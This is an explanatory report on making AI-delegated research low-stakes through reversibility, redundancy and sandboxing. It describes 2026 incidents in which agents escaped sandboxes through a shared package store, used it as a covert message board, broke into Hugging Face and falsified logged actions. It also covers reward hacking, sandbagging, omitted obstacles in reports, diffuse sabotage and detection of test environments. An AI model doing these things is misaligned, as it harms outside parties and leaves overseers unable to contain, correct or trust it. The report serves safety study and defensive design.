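# Reversibility and redundancy in research delegated to AI

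## What delegated research is, and what makes its steps low-stakes

Delegated research is scientific or technical work in which AI agents carry out most of the steps between an idea and a reported result. A delegated research workflow is the whole chain of these steps. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps. For example, it might read files, write a program, run it, and change it based on the output. People usually still choose the question and act on the answer, but they may look at very little of the work in between, so it matters a lot how easily they can find and fix mistakes there.

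Two properties of a workflow affect how much harm a mistake does. Reversibility means that the work can be restored to its state before the mistake. Redundancy means that more than one person, program or model could detect the mistake. Engineers have long relied on both, mostly to protect against parts that break at random. In delegated research, the part that fails is a model, and the worry is that a future model might cause the failure on purpose.

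### From idea to decision

The research group Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits these into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the same phases to the company's own use of agents. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent output. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People at the company still set priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers delegate more of the research process to AI.

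Agents do better at some research steps than others. In October 2026 they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If agents are better at writing up work than at building the software behind it, a clear report is weak evidence that the software was sound.

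An invented example, which will recur, shows the chain of steps. A laboratory wants its next model to give fewer deceptive answers. An agent proposes that certain documents in the training data cause the deception. Other agents write a filter, a program that scores every document and drops the worst. They train one small model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then give both the same 500 test prompts. A grading script, which an agent also wrote, marks each answer as deceptive or not. An agent analyzes the marks and writes in a report that the filter cuts the rate of deceptive answers from 12% to 4%. A research lead reads the report and decides whether to use the filter in the next production training run, which produces the model the laboratory will release.

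The number of deceptive answers fell from 60 to 20. Luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the drop. If the answers are independent of one another, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 percentage points, and the drop of 8 points is nearly five times that. But the calculation assumes that the script graded correctly, that the 500 prompts played no part in building the filter, and that a second pair of training runs would show the same gap. The research lead has only the agents' reports as evidence for any of this.

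Real filters have had more modest results. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a model's reading of UltraChat, a collection of chat data, to flag examples likely to cause misbehavior, then removed them. Models trained on the remaining data mostly chose fewer bad answers on multiple-choice questions, but an audit of their behavior in open-ended conversation found little advantage over keeping everything. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), filtering out text about AI brought marginal gains at best once the training data included extra examples of good AI behavior. These experiments measured different things from the invented one, so they do not show that 4% is impossible. A research lead who knew of them would still want the 4% checked, and would ask whether it carries over from test prompts to ordinary use.

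### Honest error, reward hacking and sabotage

If the 4% is wrong, the most ordinary explanation is honest error, a mistake that doesn't serve any goal of the agent's. Perhaps the model trained on filtered data returns more blank answers, and the grading script counts a blank as honest. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents try to rediscover known scientific findings, sorts such failures by research stage. Agents leave out a control condition in planning, extract answers incorrectly in implementation, run the experiment on very few samples, or follow all the right steps and then misread the data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports another cause from its logs, where agents could no longer use their instructions after the software condensed their long working history to save space.

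The test can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates, after an audit, that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If the same share of the 500 prompts were faulty, about 150 of them would measure something other than deception, and a reader couldn't tell this from the two percentages.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. An agent told to bring the rate below 5% might try forty filters against the same 500 prompts and report the best. The reported rate would be low, but the model might be no more honest than before. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 tasks, with instructions that neither requested nor forbade exploits. The rate of reward hacking was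 2.9% on narrow tasks, where the agent had to deliver a particular working artifact, and 30.5% on open-ended tasks that resembled a research pipeline. Every model did it on at least three tasks. On a task about certifying a model, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

The researchers think the danger arises because a research agent controls both the result and the evidence for it, as the agents in the filter example do. The 30.5% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in laboratories, since the researchers chose tasks with loose graders. The more useful finding for designing safeguards is that the structure of the task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model did. In 27 of the 51 runs where the researchers could date the start of the hack, it followed something the agent had come across, such as exposed test labels or a lenient scoring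 rule. A laboratory can remove many of these opportunities to cheat without improving the model.

Honest errors can be hard to distinguish from habits learned in training. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both of the models in that title were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. If the filter report leaves out that 90 of the 500 prompts timed out, the omission might be a slip or a habit that training rewarded because tidy reports scored better.

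Deliberate sabotage is harm that an agent intends. Here, an adversarial AI is a model that deliberately works against its overseers, knows the safeguards and chooses when to act. Current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance, as *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports. In simulations, however, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) observed frontier models covertly changing code and mislabeling transcripts. The reason to prepare is mostly what later models might do.

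Sabotage can be concentrated or diffuse, and the two call for different defenses. Concentrated sabotage does its harm through one act or a few, such as a false 4% in the report used to decide on the filter. Diffuse sabotage works through many small acts, none serious alone. An agent might make each of two hundred study designs a little weaker than it could have, so that a laboratory's safety research slows down or drifts. In a 2026 assessment of the risks from its models, Anthropic lists targeted undermining and diffuse sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) of safety research as separate pathways. To stop concentrated sabotage, the laboratory has to find one thing in time. With diffuse sabotage it has hundreds of chances to notice something, but there may be no single study that looks bad enough to prove anything, and repairing the damage could mean redoing years of work.

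All these causes can produce the same false 4%, and the research lead cannot tell from the number which one did. The cause affects what a second look is likely to find. Honest errors occur regardless of where the checks are, so a fresh run by someone else has a fair chance of exposing one. Reward hacking skews results towards whatever the metric favors, and a second agent given the same metric may well skew them the same way. An adversarial AI would put the flaw where it expects nobody to look.

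### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a setting as low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do much harm before people correct them. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters. When stakes are low, developers can let a model make mistakes in a new situation, collect the data and retrain it, because the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm.

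The formal version concerns an AI that makes T decisions in sequence. Uₜ(y) is the utility people can expect if the AI outputs y at decision t and from then on behaves as an aligned system would, that is, as its overseers intend. The bound ρ (rho) limits how much the choice of one output can change Uₜ. Data from decisions up to t can shape the model that makes decision t + k, where k is a delay counted in decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within O(ρk√T), where the O hides a constant factor.

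The condition that the AI behaves well from then on ensures that each decision is counted only for the damage it does itself. Suppose that aligned decisions throughout would bring 100 units. After the first actual decision, the most that can still be achieved is 97. The second decision leaves that maximum unchanged, and the third lowers it to 92. The losses are 3, 0 and 5, which add up to the total shortfall of 8. In general, let aₜ be the aligned output at step t and yₜ the actual one. Then Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) equals Uₜ(yₜ), because both describe a system that has made its actual decisions up to t and behaves well afterwards. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total loss is the sum over all t of Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ).

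Online learning theory provides bounds for sums like this. After each decision, gradient descent, the standard training method, shifts the model a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with a single bottom), the total excess loss grows no faster than √T, so the average per decision shrinks towards zero. Nobody has to foresee unusual situations, because the model trains on them as they come up.

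The guarantee becomes useful only after enough decisions. Each decision loses at most ρ, so the total loss over T decisions can never exceed ρT, even if no one retrains anything. Ignoring constants, the guarantee's bound of ρk√T is smaller than ρT only when T exceeds k².

| Delay k, in decisions | Decisions before the bound beats ρT | Bound after 1,000,000 decisions, as a share of ρT |
|---|---|---|
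| 10 | over 100 | 1% |
| 100 | over 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 1,000,000 | 100% |

Because k counts decisions rather than days, faster research lengthens the wait before the bound helps if retraining still takes the same number of days. Suppose a laboratory's retraining takes effect after 20 working days. At 5 decisions a day, k is 100, and the bound starts to help after 10,000 decisions, or 2,000 working days. If agents raise the pace to 50 decisions a day and the delay stays at 20 days, k is 1,000 and the bound starts to help after 20,000 working days.

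This pessimism is partly due to the bound being loose. A laboratory could in principle keep k copies of the learner and rotate decisions among them, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. For convex losses, the total is then about ρ√(kT), which is less than ρT once T exceeds k. So k² describes what Christiano's bound guarantees, and actual losses may fall sooner.

A more serious weakness is that the proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano answers that where gradient descent fails to find the best model, it handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. That may satisfy someone choosing between two ways to train, but a laboratory that could have left the work to its own researchers would want a comparison with them, which the bound does not provide.

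Nobody can compute the utilities, either. Whether it was right to adopt the filter, for example, may depend on how the released model behaves two years later. Christiano settles for the weaker aim that the system do as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people can judge at the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the formula for the errors left by an imperfect objective, so the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). Here ε′ is the share of cases in which a model still goes wrong after being trained as well as that objective allows. The added term grows linearly with T. If k is 10 and ε′ is 1%, the two terms are equal at a million decisions, and beyond that the errors the objective misses make up most of the bound. Retraining more often does not reduce them, because the training signal does not mark them as errors.

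### Low stakes in a research workflow

Buhl and colleagues apply the definition to an AI research agent that might produce false papers. The agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and replaces one to two weeks of human labor in that time. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter. Meanwhile, they keep retraining the agent through debate, a method in which two AI systems argue over an answer before a judge. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. If the agent takes n actions in a period and a share ε of them are bad, the argument requires nε to be well below Z.

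For example, with 2,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, they should expect two bad actions. If effective sabotage takes 20, the risk is remote. If it takes one, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86%. In the filter example, one seems to be enough, because a single false percentage settles the decision. Buhl and colleagues try to keep Z high by having a separately trained checker examine the final paper repeatedly and accepting the paper only if it passes every time. They also need each period to be isolated from the next so that bad actions can't add up across resets. They say the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that it fails where stakes are high because the retraining would come after the harm.

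Reversibility affects ρ. Suppose the filter is useless and also throws away good documents. If the laboratory finds out before the production run, it loses a few days' work. If it finds out afterwards, it may lose the whole run, or only part of it if it kept the unfiltered data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its training state) from before the filter was introduced. The same false report can therefore have a small or large ρ, depending on what the laboratory saved.

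Faster detection reduces k, the delay before retraining takes effect, because no one can retrain the model on a harmful act until it is discovered. But for a laboratory's largest decisions, a shorter delay does little to improve the guarantee. If the laboratory makes 50 decisions as important as the filter in a year, k would have to be 7 or less for Christiano's bound to improve on ρT within that year. Until the bound improves on ρT, the only guarantee is ρT itself, and the only way to improve it is to make each decision less harmful to get wrong.

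Redundancy raises the chance that someone notices an error. A check that catches 70% of false results misses 30%. Adding a second check of the same quality lowers that to 9% if the two fail independently, but the figure stays close to 30% if they share a blind spot. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

Assessing decisions one at a time can miss some harms, and Christiano warned that a world can deteriorate gradually through individually harmless decisions. Westover, in a set of notes on the definition, imagines a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, each harmless until all of them hold, and leaves open whether such a case is low-stakes. Under Christiano's definition, it seems to be high-stakes. If the AI meets 99 of the preconditions and then behaves well, nothing bad happens, so those steps cause no loss. The hundredth step causes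 the entire loss, which makes ρ as large as the catastrophe. In research, the preconditions might be a hundred slightly skewed findings, and the last step a decision to release a model based on them. A laboratory that estimated ρ from the findings one by one would get a small number and underestimate the stakes of the release.

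## Running experiments in a sandbox

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. If an agent deletes the wrong files or fills a disk, the laboratory discards the environment and starts another, losing little more than time. In Christiano's terms, a sandbox lowers ρ, the most harm that one decision can do. But an experiment needs openings in the sandbox to let data and software in and results out. In the incidents of 2026, agents mostly reached outside systems through openings that someone had left for a good reason or by mistake.

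### Layers of isolation

An operating system runs each program as a process and keeps one process from reading another's memory. This is weak protection against an agent, because a process normally has all the permissions of the person who started it. An agent running this way on a researcher's workstation can delete anything the researcher can.

A container gives a group of processes its own files and view of the network. Containers on one machine still share a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and runs its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that puts each coding agent in a small virtual machine, with further controls on the network, project files, container software and credentials (passwords and access keys).

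The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its *Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts restrictions along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is protected, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. A setup can be strict on one axis and open on another. For example, a virtual machine with full internet access protects the host well but doesn't protect systems it can reach online. In AISI's design, the model runs outside the sandbox and a controlling program passes each command the model requests into it, so destroying the sandbox doesn't affect the model or the controlling program.

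This arrangement also keeps credentials away from the agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has the controlling program make all calls to the model, using a short-lived token. University of Cambridge guidance for its developers describes a similar setup, in which the login token stays on the host. An agent that accidentally prints every secret it can find in such a sandbox will not expose these tokens. METR's network rules list each permitted host by its exact name. A researcher can also disconnect a scoring program or hidden test set from the network so that the agent cannot reach it.

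Shared services are harder to contain. Almost every experiment needs software libraries, and laboratories often supply them through a package store, an internal server that downloads libraries from the internet and passes them to the sandboxes. The store sits outside every sandbox and has more access than any of them. Docker blocks direct network traffic between sandboxes, but it tells users to treat tool servers running on the host as trusted, because the virtual machine doesn't enclose them. A package store needs the same caution. If two sandboxes can write to it, they can exchange information without a direct connection.

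### The filter experiment in a sandbox

The filter experiment needs more than a basic sandbox because the agents have to read the training documents, install libraries, and train two small models on graphics processors. A virtual machine with a read-only copy of the documents, a fixed list of packages and no internet access would cover most of this, but not the graphics processors. At the strict isolation level in METR's system, a researcher has to allow a graphics processor explicitly, so a training experiment needs an exception to the strictest settings.

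The 500 test prompts belong in a separate sandbox, along with a grading script that a person has checked. The agents submit a trained model and get back a score. This keeps them from building the filter around particular prompts, but an agent that can submit forty models can still pick one that scored well by chance. The laboratory therefore also has to limit the number of submissions.

AI Engineer, a site for software developers, recommends recording what may enter a sandbox, what may leave and what survives afterwards, with evidence for each claim. In its example, one selected file leaves with an export record, and the system destroys the working data. For the filter, the exports would be the filter program, the training logs, the report, and the 1,000 marked answers from the two models. A reviewer can read a program of a few hundred lines, and a script outside the sandbox can recount the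 marks. A reviewer cannot usefully read the trained models, because a model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-gigabyte file of numbers. The laboratory can keep that file in restricted storage and load it only in another sandbox. But the filter program eventually has to run on the real training data. Its last test in isolation is a trial on a copy of that data in a fresh sandbox.

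The sandbox doesn't ensure that the 4% figure is correct. If the grading script counts blank answers as honest, the sandbox can work perfectly and the report, which is allowed out of it, will still contain the wrong figure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its tests had not covered. One of them, recounted in Schmalbach's *An OpenAI Model Spent an Hour Finding a Sandbox Flaw*, happened during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its result only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, and published the result. OpenAI restored limited access after adding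 new tests, more alignment training and monitoring of whole runs. The research itself may have been sound. The harm was the disclosure, which resetting a sandbox can't undo once outsiders have read the result.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented failure of a research sandbox so far. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report.

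Each run had its own container, with its network limits set separately. The containers had no direct internet access and got their libraries from an internal package store, which was connected to the internet. Many workloads used the same credential for that store. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its released products to measure the models' full ability.

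The first signs came in May, during training rather than in a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12 an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, but the leaders responsible for incident response either did not learn of the board or did not understand its significance.

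On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. A test of hacking skill produces suspicious traffic even when it goes as planned, which may have made the alert look less serious than it was.

The evaluation continued until the volume of agent activity crashed the store on July 4. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control over it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents regained internet access less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online, and had a new message board later that day. The rebuild had wiped the old messages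 but did not change the model behind most of the activity, which had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access existed.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion, and agents running the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

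METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three researchers to examine the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were in contact with one another when they should have been isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

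Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered a security tool. The agents had read 956 stored secrets by 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until July 20. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the detection delay at about a week. It was nine days from the start of the intrusion, and the June alert was by then more than three weeks old.

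The cleanup required much more than discarding a few containers. Responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, and removed the package store from the research environment. On July 19, a different internal model had already found access material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator control.

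OpenAI also withdrew the model's checkpoints. By July 23 it had shut down the workloads that used this family of models and locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later, staff found another checkpoint from the family still in light use and shut it down, which shows that a laboratory can withdraw a model completely only if it has kept track of every copy. The company moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies left in their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

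OpenAI had assumed that runs in separate containers were separate, although they shared a service. It had also assumed that runs without direct internet access had no internet access at all. The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues depends on the same separation between work periods. In OpenAI's case, notes and access material remained after the runs that produced them had ended. An agent could continue from where an agent in another run had stopped, and resetting its own container would not have prevented this.

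### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations in six of those runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without escaping the sandbox. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another case, a harmful package that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. The two organizations that Anthropic had so far managed to contact had not noticed anything.

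Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, but it changed its view in September. In its later assessment, it describes a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, and blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself in the original incident but continued the attack in most reruns.

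Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment. That is consistent with its revised view, since the models got out through the open connection but failed to stop because of their reasoning. A laboratory that fixed only the misconfiguration would be relying on every later environment being free of similar mistakes.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to see what the models could do under realistic conditions. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. The agents did not try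 to break out of their virtual machines. But one left public messages that later agents found and used, so runs that AISI had separated were in contact through an outside website.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found no harm to the outside world from the incident, though it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

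| | Agents' internet access | Time from act to discovery | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked directly, open through a shared service | July 11 to July 20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic | Blocked in the plan, open by mistake | Up to seven months | A search of old transcripts |
| AISI | Open on purpose | July 25 to July 28 | An alert about outgoing data |

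All three sets of incidents come from hacking tests, which reward persistence and the search for weaknesses, so it would be a mistake to apply AISI's 10 in 122 to a laboratory's ordinary experiments. But these cases are not isolated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also reported a model that hacked real systems during testing. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's first warnings, in May, came from agents looking for missing files.

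### Remedies and production safeguards

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster. The layers should be independent, so that a compromised workload cannot open its own way out. But if an engineer generates the rules for both layers from one list of permitted addresses, a wrong entry in that list opens both, which is a common-cause failure. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share.

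Other changes concern the speed of the response. In August, OpenAI was building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or task. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the evaluation continued because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. The company also paused some training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

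Anthropic concluded that it had relied mostly on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its new rules for hacking tests, which start with no internet access and keep the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox. Before every evaluation, testers have to check that the sandbox is sealed and confirm that the task is solvable. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. In its own tests, Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts before the command executes and alerts a person.

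OpenAI also checked whether its existing production safeguards would have helped. Its automatic review, in which a second model examines risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. OpenAI has since deployed a monitor for models' written reasoning, which would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a new test based on ExploitGym, the instructions and software from its products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

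OpenAI had left these safeguards off during the evaluation and obtained all of these results afterwards. Its investigators had tuned their monitoring to the kind of behavior they already knew had occurred. Blocked agents might also have tried something else, and replaying old records cannot show what. Someone also has to act on a flag. On June 27 the security staff already had an alert and had traced it to the right evaluation. In a similar check, Anthropic found that its offline monitors would not have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor also accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation.

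### Accident, score-seeking and sabotage

A correctly configured sandbox almost guarantees that an agent won't accidentally damage the systems around it. If an agent deletes the wrong directory, an ordinary container or virtual machine will usually contain the loss, because the agent isn't trying to escape. AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern when it released its toolkit. The remaining risk is to whatever the laboratory shares with the sandbox. Cambridge's guidance lists the project's working files as available to the agent, and if those are the only copy, isolation won't save them. Isolation can also fail if the settings aren't what people think they are. Everyone involved thought Irregular's environments were sealed, but a simple connection test before each run could have shown that they weren't.

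Agents that seek a score push much harder against the sandbox's boundary, especially when the task seems impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The risk of an escape also grows with the number of runs. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent runs succeeds is 63%. If the agents share a service, they can all use a way out that one of them finds. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments.

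In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if a laboratory does nothing else, because the agents will be much more capable in six months and may have the same motives. She seems right about the long run. But closing a connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and AISI's virtual machines contained the agents, so basic isolation is still very useful. Laboratories can also reduce the motive by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for reporting broken ones. In the filter experiment, the agent should be able to report, without penalty, that it could not get the rate below 5%.

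An agent seeking a higher score can corrupt an experiment without leaving the sandbox if it can reach the test prompts or the grading script. It may also tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some logged actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. Laboratories should therefore keep the authoritative log outside the sandbox, where the controlling program can write it.

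An adversarial AI would be harder to catch than the July agents. Those agents crashed a shared server and wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. A model working against its overseers would have good reason to avoid crashing the server or writing about deception. It could also behave well until it had more access. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers asked an agent in a restricted sandbox to find out where it was. It identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name, and concluded that it was in a test. Removing more clues may not help, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue. Good behavior in a sandbox is therefore weak evidence of how an adversarial AI would behave with more access.

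The sandbox boundary may also fail. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports tests inside a hardened virtual machine in which frontier models often escaped badly configured containers but solved none of the hardest cases. The July agents later got past OpenAI's controls using previously unknown flaws. A sandbox can still make an adversary's task slower and riskier, particularly with independent layers and a quick shutdown, but a laboratory should not count on it to contain an agent.

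Even if a sandbox had a perfect boundary, an adversarial agent could still do harm through the outputs it is allowed to export. If it reports a false figure, such as 4%, whoever inspects the exports has one chance to catch it. An agent can also carry out diffuse sabotage without ever leaving the sandbox.

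## Undoing changes to code, data and live systems

A laboratory can discard a sandbox, but it has to keep the shared code, training data and running services that its research eventually changes. Once someone merges the filter program into the laboratory's code, a mistake in the filter affects everyone who uses that code. To remove the mistake, the laboratory then has to undo that one change without losing the work that people and agents have done since.

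Sometimes the laboratory can use rollback, which returns a system to a state saved earlier, such as by restoring a deleted file from a copy. Where an exact return is impossible, it may still be able to use compensation, a further action that makes up for the effect, such as cancelling a hardware order and paying the cancellation fee.

### Five reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five Reversibility Classes according to what recovery would take. For each class, it suggests a policy for how freely an agent may act.

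| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
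| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without a person |

An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever undoes the change already has the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A message to outsiders is therefore R4 even if the sender can delete it, because its readers may remember it. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and any action the classifier doesn't recognize counts as R4.

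Applied to the filter example, the scheme gives roughly these classes.

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the training documents and propose a cause | R0 | The agent changes nothing and sends nothing outside |
| Write the filter and the grading script | R1 | The laboratory keeps the earlier versions of its files |
| Remove the flagged documents | R1 on a copy, R4 on the only copy | Nobody can restore a document that no longer exists anywhere |
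| Train the two small models | R2 | The computing time is gone, but a new run has a known price |
| Run the 500 prompts and mark the answers | R1 | The marks are files that the laboratory can replace |
| Send the report to the research lead | R1 before the lead reads it, R2 afterwards | A correction can follow, but the lead may have acted already |
| Use the filter in the production run | R3 | People have to stop the run and decide where to resume |
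| Release the model | R4 | Outsiders have used it |

If an agent that designs filters sees the test prompts, restoring the files doesn't make the prompts a fair test again. The laboratory has to write new prompts, which compensates for the exposure rather than undoing it.

The classes describe actions that succeed as requested, and don't cover whether the request was a good idea. Changing a grading script so that it counts blank answers as honest is an R1 change, because anyone can restore the earlier version. The harm comes later, when the production run and the release rely on the script's output. A laboratory should use the table to see where it needs a reliable check before going on, and should not treat R1 steps as harmless.

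### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and more lenient for six.

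The 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because the only reviewer was a coauthor who approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. But the disagreements have a pattern. The sample included all 31 tools listed in the registry as restorable, and the review kept only one of them in R1. It moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who can carry out the recovery. Both depend on a laboratory's own setup, so the laboratory can't settle them by reading a tool's description. A wrong label does the most harm in R1, because that class lets an agent change things without asking.

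Tools can also carry hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". For 118 of the 481 tools that allowed a comparison, the hints implied a different class from the registry's. The hints also can't express compensation. The classifier followed its rules in all 738 checks, but the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks can't show that the rules are right.

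### Version control, snapshots and transactions

Version control keeps the history of a project's files. Git, the most common system, stores a chain of commits, each of which records the state of the files and points to the commit before it. A reset moves the project back to an earlier commit. A revert adds a new commit that cancels an old one and keeps the commits made since, so it is usually the safer choice for shared code.

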